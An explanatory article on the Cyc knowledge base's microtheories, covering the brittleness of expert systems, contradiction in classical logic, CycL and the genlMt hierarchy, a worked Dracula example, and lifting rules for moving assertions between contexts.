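# Cyc's Microtheories: Context, Consistency and the Cost of Hand-Built Common Sense

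## The Cyc project and its first, undivided knowledge base

Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia") is a computer system that stores everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic and draws conclusions from them. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp took it over in the mid-1990s. People wrote most of the content by hand. For the first five years they kept all of it in one pool, as if every statement held everywhere. In 1989 they began dividing it into named contexts called microtheories. Two microtheories may contradict each other, but the builders want each one to be internally consistent.

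Cyc's developers needed to divide the knowledge base partly because of the kind of knowledge they were writing down and partly because of how classical logic treats contradictions.

### Knowledge that goes unsaid

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of the knowledge the project wanted to capture. You have to be awake to eat. You can usually see other people's noses, but not their hearts. Nobody remembers an event that has not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even children's ones, leave such things out because their writers safely assume that readers already know them. Lenat remarked that telling them to another person would probably confuse or insult that person.

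Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), the article that laid out the original plan, defined common sense as the knowledge that an encyclopedia's writers take for granted, for instance that one object can't be in two places at once. It also offered a looser definition, the knowledge that people use most often, which includes how human-sized objects move, what tools are for, and how people deal with each other. The philosopher Copeland's *CYC*, a critical case study of the project, described the goal as a large share of the "consensus reality" of a twentieth-century Westerner, which tied it to a particular place and time.

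### Why expert systems broke

The practical motive was a weakness in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs held some hundreds of if-then rules, which engineers had gathered from specialists in a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. They often did impressively well within that field but failed outside it, usually with no sign that anything was wrong. Researchers called this brittleness.

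Lenat and his co-authors illustrated the problem with a medical rule that looks harmless: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has *x*. The rule works for a sore throat but works badly when *x* is something people may falsely claim or deny, such as a family history of insanity. An engineer who notices the error can add an exception ("unless the patient might lie about *x*"), but then somebody has to list the things people lie about and update the list as social attitudes change. Other kinds of exception then turn up and have to be handled too.

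The deeper problem was that the program contained nothing about doctors, patients or interviews. `AskedInInterview` was only the name of a function that returned yes, no or unknown. The engineer could have replaced every word in the rule with an arbitrary code, so that it read "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)", and the program would have run exactly as before. Lenat and colleagues called this a "knowledge illusion" because the rule's human readers supplied its meaning themselves.

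Their remedy was to tie each such term to a general model of the world. The expert who entered the medical rule would place `AskedInInterview` under the general concept of querying, which sits under communicating. Cyc would already hold a few conditions for successful communication and memory: the listener can understand the message, the speaker wants to convey it, and the memory is accurate. If you negate each condition, you get a list of ways for the medical rule to fail. The patient didn't understand the question, or didn't want to give the true answer, or misremembered; or the doctor misunderstood the reply. Nobody has to think of these exceptions while writing the rule, and the same few conditions serve every other rule that involves one person telling another something. (The dialogue in the article is an illustration of the design, not a trial on a working diagnostic program.)

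### The plan: write first, read later

Lenat argued that people had to type in common-sense knowledge because a program would already need some of it to read or learn. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence", a reader knows at once who "they" are in each. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the reader relies on knowing a little about police and demonstrators. Lenat thought learning also depends on prior knowledge, because people learn new things at the edge of what they already know.

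The team planned to write the first part of the knowledge base by hand, about a million statements covering a good fraction of the required knowledge. From the mid-1990s, programs that could read and learn would take over and build on it. Lenat recalled in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had expected little chance of success when they started, but saw no alternative.

The team's raw material was a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They did not want the facts in it so much as the facts missing from it. The plan was to take about 400 articles, as unlike one another as possible, and to put each through a fixed routine:

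1. Encode what the article states.
2. Move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds.
3. Write down the common sense that the author presumed, and encode that too.
4. Do the same for whatever the reader must supply between one sentence and the next.
5. Pose questions that a person who had read the article could answer, and add whatever was missing when Cyc got one wrong.

After that, a larger staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the entry for something similar and editing it.

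The first article they tried was a short one on coke, the fuel. From it they wrote down that if you split a piece of coke you have two pieces of coke, that heating starts at some time and stops later, and that people generally run an industrial process because its products are worth more than what goes into it. Step 4 mattered more in stories. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had given them the pair "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Connecting the two sentences requires knowing that Wellington was still alive, that he heard the news, that news of famous people travels, and that an old enemy would take an interest in it.

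### From frames to CycL

At first the builders stored all this in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with named slots. The frame for coke had a slot for its color (gray) and another for the process that leaves it as a residue (coking). Frames are convenient for facts of the form "this thing has this property with this value", but many ordinary statements don't have that form. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" reports a belief about a desire. Frames were also awkward for "every" and "some", as in "every married person married someone", and for statements about other statements, such as a note on who entered a rule and when.

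So the team moved to a language based on first-order logic, which is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some" as applied to objects and their relations. The language is CycL, and its builders added extensions to it wherever first-order logic fell short. Its formulas put the relation first and the things related after it. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, used it to describe the day in 1520 when Martin Luther burned a papal document at Wittenberg. In their notation, the formula

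`(isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)`

means that the burning was a social gathering. The relation `isa` links an individual thing to a collection it belongs to. A different relation, `genls`, links a collection to a broader one:

`(genls SocialGathering Event)`

In English: every social gathering is an event. Rules use `implies`, with a question mark in front of each variable. The rule that connects the two relations is

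`(implies (and (isa ?X ?TYPE1) (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)) (isa ?X ?TYPE2))`

or, "if X belongs to a collection, and that collection falls under a broader one, then X belongs to the broader one as well". Put the three formulas together and it follows that the burning was an event, so that whatever Cyc contains about events in general applies to it. One more formula will be useful below:

`(disjointWith SocialGathering ConflictEvent)`

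This means that nothing is both a social gathering and a conflict. Each statement in the knowledge base, whether fact or rule, is called an assertion.

### What one contradiction does

Logic gave Cyc's builders expressive power and a precise account of what follows from what. But in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If the knowledge base contained both a statement and its negation, it would imply everything, including "spiders have three legs".

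1. *p* (an assertion in the knowledge base)
2. not-*p* (another assertion in the knowledge base)
3. *p* or *q* (from line 1, since an "or" statement is true when either side is)
4. *q* (from lines 2 and 3, since one side must be true and line 2 rules out *p*)

The argument works for any *q*, so the same four lines prove that spiders have nine legs and also that they have none. Logicians call this principle *ex contradictione quodlibet*, "from a contradiction, anything". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, it became standard towards the end of the nineteenth century, when logic took on its mathematical form. The principle holds in classical logic, but paraconsistent logics block the inference, so not every reasoner has to accept it.

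A contradiction in the knowledge base may do no harm in a working program, because no program lists all the consequences of what it holds. It searches for a proof of a particular question for a limited time, and may never use the contradictory statements. But one common method of automated proof is to assume that the answer is no and then look for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains one, the search can find it and return a "yes" that has nothing to do with the question.

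Contradictions are also hard to spot, because *p* and not-*p* are seldom both stated outright. Suppose one person enters a wedding party as a `SocialGathering`, and another, working from a news report about a brawl there, enters the same party as a `ConflictEvent`. The two assertions conflict only because of the `disjointWith` formula above, which a third person may have written years earlier. Comparing every pair among 100,000 assertions would take about five billion comparisons and would still miss this contradiction, which involves three assertions.

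### True rules that collide

Good common-sense rules contradict each other when you leave out the setting each one assumes. This is a worse problem than the wedding party, which could pass for a data-entry mistake that more care might have prevented.

Lenat's own example, simplified, is "if two people are face to face, each can see the other's nose". Another common-sense rule is that nobody can see anything in total darkness. Suppose Ann and Bob are sitting across a table at night when the power fails. The first rule implies that Ann can see Bob's nose, and the second implies that she can't. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including that spiders have three legs. Yet neither rule is a mistake. Whoever wrote the nose rule was picturing a lit room with people who were awake, sighted and more or less healthy, and didn't think to mention these conditions. The other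 half of Lenat's example, that you can't see people's hearts, fails in an operating theatre.

The conflict is clearer in fiction. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, considered the assertion "Pigs can talk", which is true in *Animal Farm*, in the film *Babe* and on *Sesame Street*, but false on a real farm. A program that discusses both novels and agriculture needs the assertion and its denial, but an undivided knowledge base can't hold the two without contradicting itself.

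The natural fix is to write the missing conditions into each rule. Lenat tried this with "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and listed more than two dozen conditions. The person must not be a baby, must be about to go outdoors, must have a free hand, and must own or be able to get an umbrella. The wind must be below hurricane strength, and the rain can't be ammonia falling on Venus. Umbrellas must already have been invented, and the culture must use them against rain and not only against sun. Lenat observed that at any given moment you have the illusion of having found all the conditions, much as programmers believe they have just fixed the last bug. Most of these conditions would also have to be written into other rules about the weather.

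Each assertion in the early Cyc carried a number for how certain it was, so the system did not treat its everyday rules as exceptionless truths of classical logic. The builders later dropped this scheme and held most assertions true by default. The numbers make the four-line proof less damaging, since a program can prefer the more certain of two conflicting assertions. But a high number on the nose rule indicates only that the rule usually works, not that it fails when the lights are out.

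### The flat world fills up

The project's working method probably made things worse. According to Lenat's 1995 account, the builders at first had to remove each assertion's dependence on context, as far as they could, before adding it to the shared knowledge base. Step 2 of the encyclopedia routine also made assertions more general. For instance, the team moved most of what they had written about irrigation up to the general concept of transporting, so that it would also apply to rain and much else. This greatly reduced the amount they had to enter. But a fact about a more general concept has to hold in more situations, and the team relied largely on introspection to judge whether it would.

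In their 1985 article, the Cyc team worked on the assumption that the ambiguities and contradictions in encyclopedia sentences would take little time, because introspection would settle most of them instantly and the team could represent the remaining disagreements explicitly in Cyc. That may well have been right about the encyclopedia, whose contributors were all describing one world in the same tone. But the assumption did not cover contradictions between sensible rules that different people had written with different situations in mind.

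Lenat recalled that between 1984 and 1989, as Cyc grew, it became steadily harder to "shoehorn every fact and rule into the same flat 'world.'" He was looking back nine years later and relying on his experience of the work, not on a measured error rate. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team gave up on the single world and began sorting its assertions into hundreds of separate contexts.

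## How microtheories are built and arranged in a hierarchy

Yuret (1997) writes in *Microtheories*, part of a critical review of Cyc, that the builders began by gathering everything they had written so far into one default microtheory called MEM, short for "most expressive microtheory". Most of Cyc's assertions were still there at the time of the project's midterm report in 1990, so the hundreds of contexts that Lenat dated to 1989 must have held only a small share of the knowledge at first. Yuret reported over 500 microtheories for 1996, and Lenat reported thousands by 1998.

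A microtheory is a named bundle of assertions that share assumptions. The assertions may share a subject, a level of detail or an interval of time, according to *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, an early overview of the system. Every assertion must belong to a microtheory. Lenat wrote in 1995 that an assertion could belong to several, while Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory* allows only one. The two accounts differ only in how they count assertions. Cycorp's *Glossary* defines an assertion as a sentence together with a truth value and a microtheory, so the same CycL sentence in two microtheories counts as two assertions.

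### The eight parts

In the design of 1989, a microtheory had two parts, its assumptions and its content. By 1998 Lenat was listing eight. Suppose a builder sets up a microtheory about going out in the rain. Its parts would be:

1. **Content.** These are the assertions themselves, such as "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and "if it's raining outside, wipe your feet on the mat".
2. **Core assumptions.** Almost all of the content relies on these, for example that the person acting is a conscious human being in modern times.
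3. **Localized assumptions.** Only some of the content relies on these. The umbrella rule needs a person with working arms, and the doormat rule needs one with working feet.
4. **A term.** CycL has an expression for the microtheory, usually a name, so that other assertions can be about it.
5. **Links to other microtheories.** The most important of these is `genlMt`, which makes one microtheory inherit the assertions of another.
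6. **Lifting rules.** These are links that carry an assertion from one microtheory into another, rewriting it if necessary.
7. **A location.** This is a set of values for time, place, culture and so on.
8. **Assertions that derive other parts from the location.** If one microtheory covers the United States in the 1920s and another covers the United States in the twentieth century, Cyc could work out the `genlMt` link from the dates.

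The location and the assertions that depend on it are part of a redesign Lenat proposed in 1998. The other parts are enough to explain how the hierarchy works.

Because a microtheory is an object in Cyc's language, like a person or a city, a builder can state who believes its contents, who wrote them or what kind of microtheory it is. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019), which covers the free public portion of Cyc, gives the example of a relation between an agent and a microtheory, meaning that the agent wants the situation described in the microtheory to come about. The situation can be arbitrarily complex, since a microtheory can contain any number of assertions.

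### Domain assumptions and the umbrella rule

The umbrella rule states one condition, that it's raining, and leaves out the two dozen others that Lenat found by introspection. Written out in full, it would have the form

(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₖ and it is raining) → carry an umbrella

where each *A* is one of the hidden conditions. The rule about wiping your feet needs many of the same conditions, and so do rules about wet roads and cancelled picnics. If a hundred rules share twenty conditions, writing every rule out in full takes 2,000 clauses. A builder who puts the hundred rules into one microtheory can state the twenty conditions once, as domain assumptions of that microtheory, and leave each rule in its short form.

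Some of the assumptions cover many conditions. "The setting is modern" includes the condition that the umbrella has been invented, and "the setting is the surface of the Earth" rules out the ammonia rain on Venus. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes a microtheory about normal physical conditions that contains "Fluorine is a gas" and "Glass has a high amount of shear strength". Both assertions depend on an unstated condition, that temperature and pressure are in the normal range for the Earth's surface this century.

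In CycL the relation is `domainAssumptions`, followed by the microtheory and the assumption. Lenat's example concerns a microtheory about infantry combat:

`(domainAssumptions MilInfantryCombatMt (implies (isa ?x Person) (isa ?x MalePerson)))`

This means that anyone mentioned in the microtheory is assumed to be male unless there is reason to think otherwise. That is reasonable for many historical armies but not for people in general, so the assumption belongs to one microtheory.

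Domain assumptions form the "if" part of every rule in a microtheory and content forms the "then" part, so the same formula has a different effect in each. Lenat's example is a microtheory about the United States. The builder first adds the domain assumption `(isa X Person)`. `X` has no question mark, so it is a name, not a variable, and the assumption works like "let X be a person" in a mathematics textbook. If the builder then adds `(citizenOf X USA)` to the content, the microtheory implies that everybody mentioned in it is, by default, a US citizen, because nothing distinguishes X from any other person. If the builder instead adds that formula as a second domain assumption, it only narrows down who X is, and nothing follows about anybody else.

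Assumptions that only some rules need don't fit this scheme. A person in an electric wheelchair who can't use their feet should still carry an umbrella, and a person who can't use their arms should still wipe their feet. If the builder made "has working arms and feet" an assumption of the whole microtheory, neither rule would apply to either person. The builder could write the condition about arms into the umbrella rule and the condition about feet into the doormat rule, but that would make the rules long again. Lenat preferred to keep both rules short and add separate exceptions, such as "a person without the use of their arms is an exception to the umbrella rule". Cyc then treats a person as an exception only if it has specific information that they are one.

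The exceptions also rest on assumptions. The umbrella rule's exception for people without working arms, for example, assumes that magic doesn't exist. Lenat imagined importing the rule and this exception into a microtheory for Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, where brooms carry buckets by themselves. An enchanted umbrella there could follow Mickey Mouse around without anybody holding it, so a lack of working arms would no longer be a reason to go without one.

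No builder can list every assumption behind a microtheory, and Lenat didn't expect anyone to. It's often easier to tell that two assertions belong together than to say what they both assume, so a builder can start with an informal comment such as "dining in a restaurant" and add a formal assumption when leaving it out leads to a wrong answer. Lenat admitted that the builders of the early microtheories wrote down very few assumptions, partly because at the time Cyc could import assertions only in trivial cases, so the effort brought little immediate benefit.

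### The hierarchy and what is visible from a microtheory

Builders connect microtheories with `genlMt`, which is short for "more general microtheory". The more specific one comes first:

`(genlMt FolkPsychologyMt HumanActivitiesMt)`

In Forbus's example, `HumanActivitiesMt` contains over 2,000 facts about everyday human actions, and the link makes all of them hold in `FolkPsychologyMt` too. People usually draw the more general microtheory above the more specific one and call it a parent.

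The relation is transitive, so if A inherits from B and B inherits from C, then A inherits from C. By convention, every microtheory also counts as more general than itself. Apart from that, the links never form a loop, and Lenat described the result as a directed acyclic graph. A loop would serve no purpose, because two microtheories that inherited from each other would make exactly the same assertions available and would amount to one microtheory with two names. A microtheory may, however, inherit directly from several others.

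`BaseKB` is at the top of the hierarchy and is more general than every other microtheory. Lenat wanted "precious little" in it, since whatever a builder puts there has to hold everywhere.

Two definitions make this exact. For any microtheory *m*, let

- **Vis(*m*)** be the set containing *m* and every microtheory above it, that is, every one you can reach from *m* by following `genlMt` links upward;
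- **Th(*m*)**, the theory at *m*, be everything that follows logically from the assertions in the members of Vis(*m*) taken together.

An assertion is visible from *m* if it is in some member of Vis(*m*). *Microtheory Expansion Vocabulary* (2011), a repost of the comments in which Cyc's builders documented their vocabulary, gives the same rule. To answer a question in a microtheory, Cyc can use only what people have asserted in that microtheory or in a more general one. The comments also distinguish between an assertion that is *in* a microtheory and one that is *true* there. The formula `(ist MT SENT)` means that the sentence is true in the microtheory, possibly because the microtheory inherits it.

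If *n* is above *m*, then Vis(*n*) is part of Vis(*m*), because everything above *n* is also above *m*. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so Th(*n*) is part of Th(*m*) as well. As you go down the hierarchy, more and more becomes true. (In Cyc this is itself only a default, because a specific microtheory may override something it inherits.)

A microtheory with two parents can also have statements in its theory that are in neither parent's theory. If one parent contains *p* and the other contains "if *p* then *q*", the child's theory includes *q* even if neither parent's does. Much of the hierarchy's usefulness comes from this.

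### Asking a question

Every question goes to a particular microtheory, and the answer depends on which one. Suppose someone asks a question in *m*.

1. Cyc follows the `genlMt` links upward from *m* and collects Vis(*m*).
2. It looks among the visible assertions for one that answers the question directly.
3. It also looks for visible rules whose conclusions would answer the question. The conditions of such a rule become new questions, which Cyc asks in *m* as well, and so on until it reaches plain facts or runs out of time.
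4. It returns the answers it has found. If it has found no proof either way, the answer is "unknown", which is different from "no".

Forbus adds that systems of this kind store the conclusions in *m*, not in the microtheories that supplied the premises. This is because a conclusion that draws on several microtheories needn't be true in any one of them.

*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) describes another AI system that uses microtheories and gives a small example. `MT1` contains `(foo Bar)` and `(foo Baz)`, and it inherits from `MT2`, which contains `(foo Quux)`. Asking for every `?x` that satisfies `(foo ?x)` returns `Bar`, `Baz` and `Quux` in `MT1` but only `Quux` in `MT2`, because facts pass only down the hierarchy, from `MT2` to `MT1`.

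### Dracula and the real world

Lenat pointed out that the narrator of *Dracula* lives in something like nineteenth-century Europe, except that vampires exist there. He estimated that 99.9% of the objects, places and relationships in the book work as they do in reality. A program that answers questions about the novel therefore needs almost all the knowledge that a program about the real world needs, plus a few assertions that are false in reality.

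The following six microtheories show how the hierarchy handles this. They are a simplified illustration, not a copy of Cyc's own.

| Microtheory | Parents | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| `BaseKB` | none | `(implies (and (isa ?X ?TYPE1) (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)) (isa ?X ?TYPE2))` |
| `PeopleMt` | `BaseKB` | `(genls Nobleman Person)` and `(implies (isa ?X Person) (needs ?X Sleep))` |
| `RealWorldMt` | `PeopleMt` | `(not (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Vampire)))` |
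| `VampireLoreMt` | `BaseKB` | `(implies (isa ?X Vampire) (fears ?X Garlic))` |
| `DraculaMt` | `PeopleMt` and `VampireLoreMt` | `(isa CountDracula Nobleman)` and `(isa CountDracula Vampire)` |
| `QuizMt` | `DraculaMt` | none |

In English, `BaseKB` has the rule that members of a collection also belong to any broader collection. `PeopleMt` adds that noblemen are people and that people need sleep. `RealWorldMt` denies that there are any vampires. `VampireLoreMt` has the rule that vampires fear garlic, and `DraculaMt` has the facts that the Count is a nobleman and a vampire. `QuizMt` is an empty microtheory that somebody has set up for asking questions about the book. `DraculaMt` has two parents, so it needs two links:

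`(genlMt DraculaMt PeopleMt)`

`(genlMt DraculaMt VampireLoreMt)`

A user might ask in `QuizMt` whether Count Dracula fears garlic, `(fears CountDracula Garlic)`. Vis(`QuizMt`) consists of `QuizMt`, `DraculaMt`, `PeopleMt`, `VampireLoreMt` and `BaseKB`. No visible assertion answers the question directly, but by the rule in `VampireLoreMt`, the Count fears garlic if he is a vampire. Cyc therefore queries `(isa CountDracula Vampire)`, still in `QuizMt`, finds it in `DraculaMt` and answers yes.

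Working out whether the Count needs sleep takes one more step, because the rule in `PeopleMt` makes the answer depend on whether he is a person. Nobody has asserted that he is, but `DraculaMt` classes him as a nobleman, `PeopleMt` classes noblemen as people, and the rule in `BaseKB` connects the two. The answer is again yes, and the author of `DraculaMt` didn't have to mention sleep. This matches the novel, in which the Count sleeps by day.

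`DraculaMt`, `RealWorldMt` and `PeopleMt` give three different answers to the question "Is Count Dracula a vampire?":

- In `DraculaMt` the answer is yes, because the assertion is there.
- In `RealWorldMt` the answer is no, because it follows from there being no vampires that the Count isn't one.
- In `PeopleMt` the answer is "unknown", because no assertion about vampires is visible from there.

The yes and the no don't clash, because `DraculaMt` is not in Vis(`RealWorldMt`) and `RealWorldMt` is not in Vis(`DraculaMt`). If someone created a microtheory below both, it would see both assertions, and in classical logic everything would then follow, including that a spider has nine legs. OpenCyc has one microtheory of this sort, `EverythingPSC`, which contains everything in all the others. Forbus calls it strongly inconsistent, but it's useful for finding out which microtheories mention a topic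 before you choose one to reason in.

The example also shows why builders have to be careful about what they put near the top of the hierarchy. If the denial of vampires were in `PeopleMt`, `DraculaMt` would inherit it and contradict itself. Whether Cyc's builders were careful enough is disputed. In the online discussion Sowa (2026), *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, complained that the company had later moved many assertions about what kind of thing something is up into `BaseKB`. Foxvog called this a major mistake, because it isn't true in every possible world that Foxvog is human or that Bilbo Baggins is a hobbit. On this view, the fact that Bilbo is a hobbit belongs in a microtheory of data about a particular world, and `BaseKB` should state only that he is an individual. Foxvog had left by the time of the change, and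 this is only one side of the design dispute.

### Why genlMt is not genls

`genls` links collections, as in "every nobleman is a person". `genlMt` links microtheories, and it means that everything true in the more general one is also true in the more specific one. Both relations are transitive and run from the specific to the general.

As a result, the theory at `DraculaMt` is larger than the theory at `PeopleMt`, whereas the collection of noblemen is smaller than the collection of people. This confused McCullough (2003), who remembered it in *Microtheories*, a note to a web-standards mailing list, as the smaller the microtheory, the more follows in it. That works if "smaller" means "lower in the hierarchy", but not if it means "containing fewer assertions", because removing premises can't add conclusions in classical logic. A lower microtheory has a larger theory because of what it inherits.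 The two relations do match if you think of a microtheory as covering all the situations in which its assertions hold, since `DraculaMt` then covers fewer situations than `PeopleMt`, just as there are fewer noblemen than people.

Inheriting from a microtheory is also easy to confuse with belonging to a collection of microtheories. `DraculaMt` would belong to Cyc's collection `FictionalContext`, written `(isa DraculaMt FictionalContext)`, and so would a microtheory for *Huckleberry Finn*. This shared membership doesn't make assertions about vampires in `DraculaMt` visible from the *Huckleberry Finn* microtheory, which would require a `genlMt` link.

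The two relations also differ in where a builder can state them. Forbus notes that `genls` assertions belong to microtheories, like most others. One person may think that only carbon-based beings can be persons, while another would include intelligent robots. Each could have a microtheory with a different `genls` link for robots. `genlMt` assertions hold globally because Cyc uses them to work out which assertions are visible. If the `genlMt` links were themselves visible only from certain microtheories, Cyc would need those links to work out whether it could use them.

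The word "general" can also mislead. Foxvog gives the example of a microtheory for Newton's laws of motion that inherits from separate microtheories for the individual laws. The microtheory for the first law is more general in Cyc's sense than the one for all the laws, because it commits you to less and can therefore be a parent of more microtheories. In ordinary speech, all the laws together make a broader theory than the first law alone. Lenat later regretted that the builders had packed several meanings into this one relation.

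### Kinds of microtheory

The reposted vocabulary comments sort microtheories into kinds, each of which is a collection. The ones that matter most for building a hierarchy are these:

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The base | What holds in every context | `BaseKB` |
| Vocabulary | How to use terms, such as how many arguments a relation takes | `UniversalVocabularyMt` |
| Theory | General rules that serve many purposes | `NaivePhysicsMt`, `BuyingMt` |
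| Data | Facts about particular things | `PeopleDataMt` |
| Fiction | What is true in an invented world | `MiddleEarthMt` |
| Problem-solving context | The material for one task, usually temporary | `QuizMt` in the example above |

A microtheory counts as fictional or mythological if at least one of its assertions is widely believed false. `FictionalContext` also requires that somebody made up the content on purpose, without believing it or expecting others to. A microtheory of Greek myths would meet only the first definition, because myths develop gradually in a culture.

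Other kinds of microtheory separate what is true from what people think, want or require. Some contain rules, such as those of boxing or an office code of conduct, which state what is supposed to happen whether or not it does. Others represent the points of view of drivers and of passengers, and hypothetical ones are for working out the consequences of an assumption without endorsing it. The collections overlap. `BaseKB`, for instance, is both a general microtheory and a "broad" one, the builders' term for a microtheory with so many assertions that choosing it does nothing to narrow a search.

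Separating theory from data lets either be reused without the other. A fictional microtheory can inherit ordinary physics and add its own facts, and Foxvog explained that it can also inherit a separate theory of how magic works. In the Dracula example, `VampireLoreMt` serves as that separate theory. A microtheory for a different vampire novel could inherit its rule about garlic without inheriting the facts about Count Dracula.

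### Assembling a project's own microtheory

According to Foxvog, someone starting a project in Cyc usually begins by creating a microtheory for it, choosing the existing theories and data it needs, and linking to each of them with `genlMt`. An engineer can choose flat or curved space, and physics with or without relativity. An economist can choose among rival economic theories. If the chosen microtheories don't contradict each other, the project can use everything in them together.

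A project can then have microtheories of its own underneath. Suppose a consultancy creates `ConsultingMt` and places one data microtheory for each client below it:

`(genlMt ClientAMt ConsultingMt)`

`(genlMt ClientBMt ConsultingMt)`

Everything in `ConsultingMt` is visible from both client microtheories, but nothing in `ClientBMt` is visible from `ClientAMt`. Cycorp uses this arrangement to keep customers' proprietary knowledge separate. An application without access to the proprietary microtheories may still be able to answer the same question, but probably by a very different proof. Cycorp also puts the views of experts who disagree into separate microtheories, so that the system can report what each expert would advise and why.

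The same scheme works outside Cyc. Nakos and Forbus describe Companion, a cognitive architecture, meaning a general design for an AI agent that combines memory, reasoning and learning. The Northwestern University researchers who build it aim to create software that can learn, reason and interact as people do. One Companion agent answers questions about the university's computer science department and remembers what its users like to eat and drink. Its knowledge base, NextKB, grew out of OpenCyc and has over 700,000 facts in 1,300 microtheories.

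Companion's developers write knowledge in files. A line such as `(in-microtheory FactsAboutJoeMt)` puts every fact after it in that microtheory until the next such line. When an agent searches its knowledge base, it first finds the facts that match the pattern of the question, then discards those that aren't true in the chosen microtheory. To solve a problem, the system can set up a scratchpad, a microtheory that inherits rules from one microtheory and facts from another so that the agent can reason with both.

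Companion is stricter than Cyc about inheritance. A microtheory cannot override anything it inherits, so a fact that holds in a parent holds in every child. Nakos and Forbus accept this restriction because it makes it much simpler to work out which facts hold in which microtheories. However, it also means that a careless assertion near the top of the hierarchy does more damage. In Cyc, the author of a *Dracula* microtheory might be able to override an inherited default that there are no vampires, but in Companion the only remedy would be to move the assertion or cut the inheritance link.

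### When the premises are in different branches

Dividing the knowledge base into microtheories can stop Cyc from reaching a conclusion it could otherwise prove. Lenat described the typical case in 1998. One microtheory contains *p*, a second contains "*p* implies *q*", and someone asks *q* in a third. Cyc can prove *q* there only if the first two are both in Vis of the third. If either is missing, the answer is "unknown", even though the knowledge base contains everything needed for the proof.

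Deleting the link from `DraculaMt` to `VampireLoreMt` produces this problem in the vampire example. The Count is still a vampire in `DraculaMt`, and vampires still fear garlic in `VampireLoreMt`. But `VampireLoreMt` is no longer in Vis(`QuizMt`), so a quiz player who asks whether the Count fears garlic learns nothing. No error message appears, and the result looks the same as if nobody had ever entered the rule. Lenat compared the problem to one in programming languages that divide code into packages, where a definition in one package can't be used in another until somebody imports it.

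Yuret had worried more broadly that dividing Cyc into microtheories might turn it back into a hundred expert systems, when Lenat's team had set out to build one large knowledge base instead. Yuret asked how microtheories could support each other without interfering with each other, and how the system would know which one to use for a given question. The hierarchy partly answers the question about support. Separate expert systems shared no knowledge, whereas `DraculaMt` and `RealWorldMt` both inherit `PeopleMt`'s assertions about sleep. The hierarchy doesn't help with choosing a microtheory, which is left to whoever enters the assertion or asks the question. Lenat listed the difficulty of that choice among the faults of the first design.

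Adding a missing link is often enough, but sometimes no link will work. Suppose `RealWorldMt` also contains the fact that Whitby is in England, and `DraculaMt` contains the fact that the Count came ashore at Whitby. If a quiz player asks whether the Count ever reached England, the proof needs both facts, so both microtheories would have to be in Vis(`QuizMt`). But then `QuizMt` would also inherit the denial of vampires, which contradicts the novel. The builder could split `RealWorldMt` and move the geography into its own microtheory, from which both the real world and the novel inherit. Otherwise Cyc needs a way to import only the fact about Whitby.

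## Moving knowledge between microtheories, and the logic of "true in a context"

To tell a quiz player that Count Dracula reached England, Cyc needs to import from `RealWorldMt` the fact that Whitby is in England, but not the same microtheory's denial that vampires exist. Cyc's builders call this kind of import "lifting". As Lenat described it, if an assertion *p* is true in context C1 and you want to use it in context C2, you should add to C2 some *p*′ that means there roughly what *p* means in C1. Sometimes *p*′ is just *p*, but often it has to differ because *p* relies on assumptions of C1 that C2 doesn't share.

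### Importing an assertion unchanged

The easiest import is from a general context to a more specific one, such as from sporting events to baseball games. The builders' assumptions about sporting events also hold for baseball games, so *p* can be imported unchanged. Cyc does this along every `genlMt` link, and the baseball microtheory can still override an inherited default such as "the game ends when the clock runs out".

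The fact about Whitby is harder to import because `RealWorldMt` isn't above `DraculaMt` in the hierarchy. A builder could instead write a lifting rule for one relation only. In simplified CycL, with a made-up relation `locatedIn`:

`(implies (ist RealWorldMt (locatedIn ?X ?Y)) (ist DraculaMt (locatedIn ?X ?Y)))`

The rule means that if one place is located in another in the real world, the same is true in the novel. It brings in the geography but not the denial of vampires, because that denial isn't a `locatedIn` statement. `QuizMt` inherits the result from `DraculaMt`, so Cyc can now prove that the Count reached England. The rule works only where the two geographies match, so a builder would need an exception for any town that the novelist had moved.

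### Adding the source's assumptions as conditions

Members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group of the 1990s, believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In a microtheory of the group's beliefs, that claim is true. Lenat asked how it would carry over to a context for the editorial position of the *New York Times*. An unsigned editorial would never state it as a fact, but might say that if the cult's beliefs are right, there is a UFO behind the comet.

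The microtheory of the cult's beliefs has a core assumption *A*, "the Heaven's Gate beliefs are right", which the newspaper's context lacks. Lifting therefore turns *p* into "if *A* then *p*". More generally, if *p* relies on several assumptions of C1 and C2 lacks some of them, the lifted form is

(*A*₁ and … and *A*ⱼ) → *p*

where *A*₁ to *A*ⱼ are the missing ones. Assumptions that the two contexts share don't appear. So lifting undoes the saving that domain assumptions make. The umbrella rule is short inside a microtheory about modern people on the surface of the Earth, but it picks up those conditions again when it leaves.

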